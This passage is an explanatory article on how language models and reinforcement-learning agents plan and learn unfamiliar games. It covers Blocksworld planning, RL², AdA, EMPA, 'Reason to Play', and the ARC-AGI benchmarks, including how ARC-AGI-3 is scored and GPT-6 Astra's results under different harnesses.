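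Removing each block in the way takes two actions, and stacking each goal block takes two more, except the lowest, which stays where it is. With three goal blocks that have 4, 0 and 2 blocks on top of them, the plan takes 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions. A short program could produce such plans without searching. A planner given only the general rules of PDDL isn't told that it can treat the towers separately, but Gemini apparently inferred this.

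When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the order of unstacking mattered, Gemini still found valid plans for about 58% of the tasks but shortest plans for only 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than the shortest plan. Even in the simpler series, it found valid plans for 58% of the tasks and shortest plans for 21%, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that successful plans were always optimal.

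Gemini's reasoning grew by about 47 tokens for each additional step in the shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model simulates the plan step by step. In "The Illusion of Thinking", by contrast, models cut their reasoning short as puzzles got harder. Gemini also did well when Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the blocks as an abstract graph, although it began to fail on smaller tasks than it did with blocks.

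### Where models still need a planner

Some other recent models do badly even on PlanBench's small disguised tasks. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5 solved 82.0% of them, Claude 4.6 60.5% and GPT-5.2 only 6.2%. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% and GPT-5.4 33.3%. These scores show that a recent model can't be relied on to plan well by default, but they don't necessarily show what each model is capable of, because the models may have done very different amounts of reasoning before answering.

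Both papers also tested an alternative to LLM-Modulo in which the language model translates the problem from English into PDDL and a classical planner does the search. With the planner, GPT-5.4 rose from 33.3% to 100% on the disguised tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 97%. Another language model graded these answers, which is less reliable than using a validator. Jiang and colleagues reached 87.3% with a model of only 8 billion weights that they had trained to write PDDL. During the test, they gave it error messages from the planning software so that it could correct its PDDL.

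A planner can guarantee only that its plan is correct for the PDDL it receives. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model describes a delivery correctly but leaves out the connection between two places, and the planner finds no solution. That error is easy to notice, but if the model added a road that doesn't exist, the planner could return a plan that passes every check and fails in reality.

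Language models can also help find shortest plans without writing the plans themselves. A search method called A\* uses a heuristic, an estimate of how many actions remain, and it guarantees the shortest plan if the heuristic never overestimates. In the three-block example, A and B both have to move, and each move takes two actions, so a heuristic that counts only these moves gives an estimate of 4. The shortest plan takes 6. *LeanPlan* (2026) combines heuristics written by a language model with proofs that they never overestimate, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model being right.

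## XLand and VGDL: learning the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing

Unlike a planner in Blocksworld, a player of an unfamiliar video game has to discover the rules, and sometimes how to win. AI researchers have approached this problem in three ways. They have trained networks on huge numbers of small games, so that the networks learn how to investigate a new one. They have written programs with the possible kinds of game rules built in, so that the programs only need to work out which ones apply. Recently, they have given unfamiliar games to general-purpose reasoning models.

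### RL²: a learning method stored in the weights

The meta-learning systems for Omniglot received their examples from the researchers. A game player has to collect its own, so it also needs to learn how to explore. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network with a memory to explore and to learn from what it found. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward, and a signal showing whether the attempt has ended. It keeps its memory across several attempts at the same task, but the researchers wipe it before a new task.

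The slow outer loop of this meta-learning is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase total reward over all attempts at a task. The fast inner loop learns a single new task by changing only the memory.

The network learns to explore without being programmed to. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that exploration follows from the objective, because information from early attempts can increase the reward in later ones. Suppose one lever always gives half a point, while a second gives a full point every time in 40% of tasks and nothing in the others. A player can try the second lever once and, if it gives nothing, use the first from then on.

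| Number of pulls | Expected points, safe lever only | Expected points, uncertain lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

If the network had only one pull per task, it would learn to use the safe lever. With two or more, training favours trying the uncertain lever and remembering what happened.

Duan and colleagues tested RL² on similar problems in which each lever had its own randomly set chance of giving a point. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, it earned 6.7 points on average, compared with 5.0 for random choices and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a strategy derived mathematically for such problems. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 points, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to copy that strategy's choices, so it was capable of a higher score, but reinforcement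 learning hadn't found the right weights.

In another test, the network had to find a target in a maze that it saw in first person. It trained on 1,000 layouts, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 others. In the best training run, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, so it was using information from the first attempt. But it sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched the maze again. Its second route was as short as its first, or shorter, in 92% of cases in mazes of the size it had trained on, and in 71% of cases in larger mazes.

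### AdA: billions of tasks in XLand

RL² had learned to explore one kind of maze. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) used the same idea to train an agent called AdA on a much wider range of tasks. AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees in first person. Each task combines a landscape, some objects, a goal, and rules about what happens when objects come near each other. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube and a new black cube.

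The designers can hide all or part of a rule. If the goal requires a purple cube and the rule for making one is hidden, AdA has to try pairs of objects until it finds the right one. A wrong pair may remove something it needs, and then it has to wait for the next attempt. But AdA always receives the goal and is told how many rules it can't see, so it has less to discover than a player who starts without knowing how to win.

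XLand 2.0 allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks, and AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion. During training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds.

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach AdA much, so Bauer and colleagues used an automatic curriculum. It keeps an archive of tasks on which AdA seems to fall furthest short of what it could achieve. Some of the time, AdA practises on a task from the archive. The rest of the time, the system tests a new random task. If AdA's estimated shortfall on the new task is larger than on the archive's least useful task, the new task replaces it. As AdA improved, the tasks in the archive became more complex. AdA did much better with this curriculum than with random tasks.

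Adaptation in XLand also depended on the type of memory. Networks that could look back at particular earlier moments through attention adapted, but a plain recurrent network, the type used in RL², did not. AdA uses a transformer, and the whole single-agent system has 353 million weights. It trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at the game's speed. For the first four billion steps, it also learned to imitate a smaller agent that had already trained in XLand. Without this imitation, a large network did worse than a small one.

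AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, without any change to its weights. It also seemed to investigate. In a task called "Wrong Pair Disappears", it tried different combinations of objects until it found the solution or reached a dead end, and in later attempts it went straight to the right objects. After eight attempts, it scored nearly as well as a version of AdA that had trained on the test tasks.

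This ability depended on how AdA was trained. Agents trained with up to six attempts per task stopped improving after 13 attempts. When Bauer and colleagues increased the training attempts to 24 and extended the memory, AdA kept improving in sessions of more than 30 minutes.

### AdA and people on 30 tasks

Bauer and colleagues designed another 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to people who had practised in XLand. Both improved over up to 13 attempts, which together took less than nine minutes. On most tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as fast as people's, especially over the first few attempts. This is the basis for the claim that AdA adapts on a "human timescale".

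The result is good evidence about the speed of improvement but weaker evidence about ability. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. To allow for such differences, the researchers also rescaled each group's results by its own best score, but this compares only the shapes of the curves, not how well the groups played. Some tasks also tested control more than learning. AdA solved one called "Small Workstation, All Rules Visible", but people failed it, probably because it required complicated movements.

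AdA failed a few tasks that people could solve. One was "Spacer Tool", in which the player has to use one object to move another. AdA had learned to find out which of XLand's familiar kinds of rules applied, but XLand's generated tasks hardly ever involve using an object as a tool. Demonstrations generally helped AdA, even though it had never trained with them, but in early tests the researchers found that human demonstrations couldn't make up for gaps in the training tasks.

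### EMPA: inferring the rules of a game

A program can also start with a list of possible rules and work out which ones hold. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built such a program and called it EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent. It plays simple games on a grid, all defined in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul introduced in 2013. A VGDL description has three main parts:

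| Part | What it defines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | How each kind of object moves | Red objects chase the player |
| Interactions | What happens when two kinds of object touch | The player picks up a green object |
| Endings | When the player wins or loses | The player wins when no blue objects are left |

EMPA sees the objects and their positions but doesn't have the description. Even with only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA scores them with Bayes' rule:

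P(description | play so far) ∝ P(play so far | description) × P(description)

EMPA starts by treating all descriptions as equally likely, so it judges them only by how well they fit what has happened. Suppose it is unsure whether a red object chases the player or moves at random. In VGDL, a random mover picks one of five options: staying put or moving one square in one of four directions. If a chaser always takes the single step that brings it closer, each such step is five times as likely from a chaser as from a random mover.

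| Steps towards the player in a row | Probability that red is a chaser |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 99% |

A single step in another direction would rule out this kind of chaser. EMPA can learn what happens on contact even faster, because it assumes that any two kinds of object always affect each other the same way. If touching a yellow object kills the player once, EMPA treats all yellow objects as deadly.

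EMPA learns the most from the first contact it observes between two kinds of objects, so one of its goals is to cause such contacts. It may carry out a long plan, such as pushing several boxes out of the way, to learn what an object behind them does.

EMPA chooses its actions by using the most probable description of the game to simulate and search possible sequences of moves. A win is usually too many moves away for a plain search to find, so EMPA also rewards simulated states that achieve a subgoal or come closer to one, and it drops states that contain nothing new. It plans far ahead when a game is predictable and only a short way when the surroundings change quickly. It can make a new plan when the game departs from its predictions.

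### EMPA against 300 people

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, most of them variants of 27 basic ones. Twenty people played each game. The researchers told them only which keyboard keys they could use and to try to work out how each game worked. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours differed between players, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance.

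The researchers measured learning efficiency as

(levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

A player who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005. EMPA was more efficient than people in about two-thirds of the games, and its score was between a tenth and ten times the human score in 79 of the 90. That range is wide. If a person finished the five levels in 1,000 steps, a program that needed 9,000 would still fall within it. But the learning curves were close in many games, usually over a few hundred steps.

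Double DQN, an improved version of the Atari system DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for two levels and never completed the rest. Tsividis and colleagues say they meant the comparison to show the value of prior knowledge, since Double DQN has none and isn't designed to learn quickly.

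Replacing EMPA's exploration with mostly random moves made it fail many games completely, and removing parts of its planner had a similar effect. Knowing the possible rules was therefore not enough, because a player that never reaches a key can't learn what it does.

### The list of possible rules

EMPA's speed depends on a good match between its built-in knowledge and the test. It considers only 14 kinds of interaction, including destroying, picking up, teleporting and transforming. It assumes that objects affect each other only by touching and that a game ends when no objects of some kind are left. The designers wrote the games in the same language, so the right description was nearly always among those EMPA could consider.

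EMPA shows that a player with suitable concepts can learn these games in minutes, but not how a player could acquire those concepts. The pen strokes in BPL, the program for handwritten characters, raised the same issue. Tsividis and colleagues leave the question open for EMPA, and they don't know whether the approach would work in worlds that fit its concepts less well.

Separating the rules from the goal lets a player who knows what every object does pursue a new goal, such as touching each kind of object exactly once. The Atari systems lacked this flexibility, which the Frostbite Challenge requires. Tsividis and colleagues say EMPA's design would make such goals easy to add, but they present this as future work.

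### Adding advice from other players

People also learn games from each other, which EMPA can't do. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, extended the approach so that a program could use written advice. Their program keeps 20 candidate descriptions of a game and weighs each one by

P(description | play, advice) ∝ P(play | description) × P(advice | description) × P(description)

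A language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, estimates the middle term. The researchers give the model a candidate description and calculate how likely it would be to write that advice for a future player. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more likely to come from someone who believes that yellow is deadly, so this advice favours descriptions in which yellow is deadly.

Colas and colleagues tested the program and 120 people on ten VGDL games with four levels each. Advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of lives people needed from 4 to 2.25, and the number the program needed from 2.5 to 1.25. The advice helped least in games that mainly required fast reactions. About 11% of messages contained mistakes, which could hurt performance. In one game, a person and the program both received a false warning about green blocks and avoided them for the first three attempts.

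The same language model did very badly when it had to play. Colas and colleagues prompted it to write out its reasoning, update its beliefs and make plans, and gave it a scratch pad for notes. Within ten lives, the model never solved more than one level of any game, and in seven of the ten games it often solved none. Advice didn't help it significantly.

### "Reason to Play": reasoning models at the same kind of game

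A year later, newer language models did far better. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen 3.5 models and three DeepSeek models. It compared them with 32 people who had learned VGDL games in a brain scanner for an earlier study, *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023).

Each person played six games with nine levels each, and later levels introduced new objects or rules. Botos and colleagues count twelve games because two groups of players each played six. Five games were the same in both groups, so there were seven different games.

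The models played in text. At each step, a model received a list of objects by colour and grid position, the score, what it was carrying, and the result of its last attempt, and it answered with a move. All its earlier observations, moves and reasoning stayed in its input. In the main test, the prompt also described in general terms how grid games work and gave hints about discovering rules, but it didn't include the rules of the game.

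One of DeepSeek V3.2's games shows how a model can learn from this. The game was Zelda, in which the player has to take a key to a door, and the prompt contained only the possible moves and the answer format. The model first had to work out which object it controlled. It moved up, saw that dark blue had gone from row 9 to row 8, and concluded that it was dark blue. After its first win, it inferred that it had to carry orange to green. Later it touched a gold object and died. It wrote that gold might have been treasure, but that this object was probably an enemy. (Even a colour name can therefore suggest something about an object.)

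### How close the models came to people

Botos and colleagues counted the steps each player took to win a level for the first time, which they call discovery. They compared the logarithms of each system's step counts with those of humans using the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which one distribution's values would have to shift to match the other. Assuming natural logarithms, which fit the step counts in the paper, a distance of 0.28 means the step counts typically differ by a factor of about 1.3, and 3.07 means a factor of about 22.

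| Player | Distance from human discovery times | Typical difference | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.28 | 1.3 times | at most 55% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 times | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.65 | 1.9 times | 59% |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 22 times | 28% |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 25 times | – |

The other six language models were between the two DeepSeek models in the table. The version of EfficientZero, the model-based Atari system, was a newer one, and its distance includes practice on easier warm-up levels. Both game-specific networks received extensive tuning for each game, so careless preparation is unlikely to explain their results. (It may have played a part earlier. Botos and colleagues found seven programming errors in the Double DQN of the 2023 brain study, including one that limited its random exploration to two of the available actions.)

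Discovery times exist only for levels that a player won, so a model can have a small distance from human timing even if it wins only the easier levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched human speed most closely but wasn't among the three models that solved the most levels, while V4-Flash had the second-highest solve rate despite being the worst match in speed.

DeepSeek V3.2 solved the most levels, but the paper reports two very different figures for it. The main text gives 65%, or 70 of the 108 levels in twelve games, and counts levels the model never reached as unsolved. An appendix gives 87%, an average over the seven different games that apparently leaves out unreached levels. Leaving them out would explain the model's 75% in Plaque Attack, which it played once, since 75% of nine levels isn't a whole number.

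The 65% is the better measure of how much of the games the model could complete, but it can't be compared directly with the human 75%. A model had to win a level twice in a row before moving on, so a model stuck on level four had no chance to win the later levels. People moved on after 60 seconds whether or not they had won. On the other hand, people had to react in real time, while the game waited for the models. The models learned at nearly human speed on the levels they won, but these differences make it unclear how large the gap in overall ability is.

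### Repeating the first winning route

After a first win, people usually won the same level again much faster. They needed a median of 32 steps per further win, and EMPA needed 34. The language models needed between 45 and 88.

One cause, visible in the models' reasoning, is that some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours. For example, a model that had gone to the door, then to the key and back to the door would do so again, even after writing that it could go straight to the key. This tendency was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it isn't a general feature of reasoning models.

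Repeating a winning route is a reasonable way to win a second time in a row if the level hasn't changed. But the smaller models also failed to react when moving characters were in different places from before. In those cases, they seem to have memorized a series of moves without making enough use of the game's rules.

Botos and colleagues also found that the language models' internal activity predicted people's brain activity about ten times as well as the game-specific networks' did, although the correlations were low, at most about 0.1. For this test, the models only read records of people's games and did no reasoning. The researchers therefore treat the result as evidence that the models represent the state of a game somewhat as people do. It doesn't show that the models learn or plan as people do.

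### Better models or a better test?

The improvement since "Language and Experience" could come from the models or from how the researchers tested them. The older model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, wasn't a reasoning model. According to Botos and colleagues, the earlier study also compressed the history of play into a single prompt at each step, while theirs kept the full history as a conversation. Most of the games and the limits on play were different too.

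The new set-up isn't enough by itself; performance also depends on the model. Given the same history, notes and hints, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved only 11% of levels, while another solved 65%.

Much of the better models' success came from reasoning. When Botos and colleagues switched reasoning off and left only observations and moves in the history, the eight models solved between 13% and 31% of levels. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 65% to 18%, or fewer than two of the nine levels per game. That is not much better than LLaMA, which solved at most one level, even though V3.2 is much newer and still had the full history.

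However, this comparison removed both thinking before each move and the ability to read earlier thoughts, so it can't show which matters more. LLaMA had also written out its reasoning and kept notes, so those habits alone don't produce a good player. Most likely, newer models reason much better and the conversation format lets them build on their earlier conclusions. Neither study tested this directly by running the old model in the new set-up and the new models in the old one.

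The language models' prior knowledge is harder to assess than AdA's, which came from 25 billion known tasks, or EMPA's, which came from a short list of rules. The language models' training text probably described many games in which keys open doors and enemies kill on contact. They may therefore have been choosing among familiar rules, much as EMPA did, although nobody had to write those rules down for them.

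Later levels of the games in "Reason to Play" added rules but never contradicted earlier ones, so the games did not test what happens when a rule stops being true. Botos and colleagues suggest adding games in which a safe object becomes deadly or two objects swap their effects. Sutton's maze learners had trouble with this kind of change in 1990, when a path they had learned was blocked. A reasoning model would also have to contend with its own earlier notes, in which it would keep reading that the object was safe.

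## ARC-AGI: a benchmark of how efficiently a skill is acquired

The models in "Reason to Play" may have done well partly because they already knew that keys open doors. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had tried to rule out that kind of advantage in 2019. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, his definition is

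intelligence = average over tasks of [ (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience) ]

Difficulty here means how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. If two systems start with one unit of prior knowledge and reach the same skill at the same task, but one needs one unit of experience and the other needs nine, the first is five times as intelligent by this measure (1/2 compared with 1/10). The formula doesn't count computation. Nobody can calculate its quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer programs, and no general method can find those.

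Chollet therefore built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to control for prior knowledge and experience. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and a basic sense of shape. This is close to the "start-up software" that Lake and colleagues described.

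### A grid puzzle

A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The solver has to work out how each input becomes its output, then apply the same rule to a new input. Here is an invented example:

- **First pair:** The bottom row is grey and a red bar lies near the top. In the output, the red bar rests on the grey row.
- **Second pair:** The right-hand column is grey and a blue square lies on the left. In the output, the blue square touches the grey column.
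- **New input:** The top row is grey and a green bar lies near the bottom.

After the first pair, a sensible guess is that objects fall. The second pair rules this out, but both pairs fit the rule that objects move to the grey edge, so the green bar should go up. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded this organisation, which runs the tests and an annual competition.

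### Program search, test-time training and o3

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by program search. Designers write a library of simple operations, such as rotating the grid or keeping only the largest shape, and the program tries combinations until one turns every example input into its output. A library of 150 operations allows about 506 million sequences of four, so the search can find only rules that take a few operations to express.

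Language models without a reasoning stage did worse. They went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, as Chollet noted in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). In the 2024 competition, test-time training reached 53.5%. Unlike in-context learning, it changes the network's weights for each puzzle:

1. The network first trains on many other puzzles.
2. For a new puzzle, the system takes the example pairs and adds rotated, mirrored and recoloured copies.
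3. It trains the network on these pairs.
4. It uses the changed weights to answer the puzzle.

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which works from two to four pairs per puzzle. Turning and mirroring each of three pairs in all eight possible ways gives 24 training pairs before any recolouring. The process resembles MAML's inner loop, although the earlier training doesn't have to prepare the weights specifically for it.

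In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a surprising jump, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) concluded that people's intuitions about AI would have to change. But o3 had trained on the public ARC puzzles, so the format wasn't new to it.

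ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its rules involve several steps or symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle. That year's winning team scored 24% by combining generated practice puzzles with test-time training. Commercial reasoning models then improved so much that by March 2026 ARC Prize no longer considered either version a sufficient test of them.

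ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from training on similar puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, and developers can repeat this millions of times. As evidence, ARC Prize cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. This is the benchmark's colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently seen ARC data, but this doesn't show how much the data raised its score. Targeted training alone can produce a high score, since a small network trained only on ARC data solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

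### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small games, each with several levels. The player has to collect evidence by playing, whereas a grid puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

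Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. At launch, the prompt for language models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and the rest covered only how to answer. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, only some tiles do anything when clicked. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn the basics, and later levels require combining what the player has learned.

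The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. They tested whether a single program that solved two games could be less than half as long as separate programs for each. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

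Only 25 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private, for the competition. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

### How the score works

For each completed level, ARC Prize compares the system's number of actions with a human baseline:

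level score = (baseline actions / system's actions)², up to 115%

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for an hour or run a thousand lines of code between them without losing points. The score therefore measures sample efficiency but not how much computation the system uses.

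Later levels have more weight. The table works through an invented five-level game:

| Level | Baseline actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 16% | 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4.54. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 30% for the game. A second cap prevents efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. With four of the five levels completed, the score can't exceed 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. (The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132% on a level and give 31% here, but its text puts the cap at 115%.)

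### The human baseline, before and after April 2026

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They received the same information as the models and had one attempt at each game. About ten people played each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's action count. On 14 April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median among players who completed the level, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out a very low action count, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. ARC Prize also raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%, so that good play on other levels could compensate for one weak level. The September description, which refers to the median player among those who finished,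 states the same rule.

Suppose five people complete a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions. The old rule set the baseline at 15 actions, and the new one sets it at 20. A system that needs 30 actions would have scored 25% under the old rule and scores 44% under the new one. ARC Prize reported that its changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but AI systems completed very few levels at the time. The difference could be much larger for a system that completes most levels.

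The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people completed each one. In ARC Prize's data for the public games, players completed all the levels in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of twelve completed another, so the baseline for that game's last level is based on two people. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

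### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Frontier models scored near zero at launch. Results since then depend on the harness as well as the model. The official harness, which ARC Prize now calls Standard, provides no tools and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible answers.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official | semi-private | 0.50% |
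| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with two memory settings | public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | semi-private | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | semi-private | 99.9% |

The 0.50% figure comes from the April edition of ARC Prize's paper, which uses the median baseline. A system that matched people on the first level of every five-level game and got no further would score 6.7%, so the March models were failing almost from the start.

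ARC Prize had already found that a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The harness lets a model search its history of moves with Python code. Claude could evidently understand the grids and use the controls. But the designers had looked at a few public games while building the harness, and ARC Prize argued that such a score partly measures the designers' intelligence. It therefore originally excluded special harnesses from its official ranking.

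OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected instead to the official harness, which deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 frames fit. The sixth level of one game takes people about 50 actions, so the start of a level could be dropped before the model reached the end.

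OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. One keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model, and on the easier public games, so the 38.3% shouldn't be compared with the official 7.8%. But the settings weren't designed for these games, and a person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also do badly.

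Some of the difference between models in the table may therefore reflect how well each one performs after losing its reasoning. This doesn't explain all the progress, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from the same company and Astra scored 55 percentage points more with notes alone.

On 3 September, ARC Prize published Astra's results with two harnesses in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI had recommended:

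| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affected the score with Provider Adapter but affected it greatly with Standard, although the lowest Standard score came from the "low" setting rather than "none". Most likely, Astra could work out the games at every setting but often lost what it had learned when it had to rely on its visible notes. ARC Prize now reports both results. It prefers Standard for comparing models because it tests them all under the same conditions, and it believes a future general AI should be able to manage with Standard.

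Companies that sell agent software have also announced near-perfect scores, such as the 99.95 claimed by Strands Agents. Scores on the public games are weak evidence. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

### How Astra played

With Standard, Astra's notes contained a compact symbolic model of each game, written in a shorthand it invented for objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", recorded a plan for moving two mechanisms, identified by their colour numbers. Another gave the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

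These notes serve much the same purpose as EMPA's descriptions of VGDL games, except that Astra chose its own notation and nobody gave it a list of possible rules. Written explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its decision, but Astra depended on these notes for much of what it remembered, because it lost its private reasoning after each move.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. In the maze game, Astra began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote one to check its predictions against what happened. This shows how well the model can play when it has tools, but the human testers couldn't run code and had no notepad.

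With Provider Adapter and the "max" setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The baseline is the median player who finished each level, so Astra didn't necessarily beat the best players. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they could complete the games.

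Astra needed less experience than people but cost roughly 20 to 40 times as much per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, and the best Standard run cost about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It regards Astra's result as a major advance but doesn't claim that Astra has this ability. All the games share one small format, their rules are deterministic, and each has a fixed goal. Real situations are often more complex, and people may have to decide which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to achieve them.

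The history of the earlier versions also suggests caution. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize warned that developers could raise a model's score by training it on large numbers of similar games, without making it better at learning anything else. ARC Prize didn't discuss whether OpenAI had done so in its report on Astra. The private games make direct memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out extensive practice with the format.

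At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Knoop described plans to release a new version each year, up to a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). By April, ARC Prize was recruiting an engineer to lead ARC-AGI-4, according to onpagenews' *Arc Prize Foundation Hiring Platform Engineer to Lead ARC-AGI-4 Benchmark* (2026). In September, ARC Prize was considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations.

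### Learn2Play Bench: rules that contradict common sense

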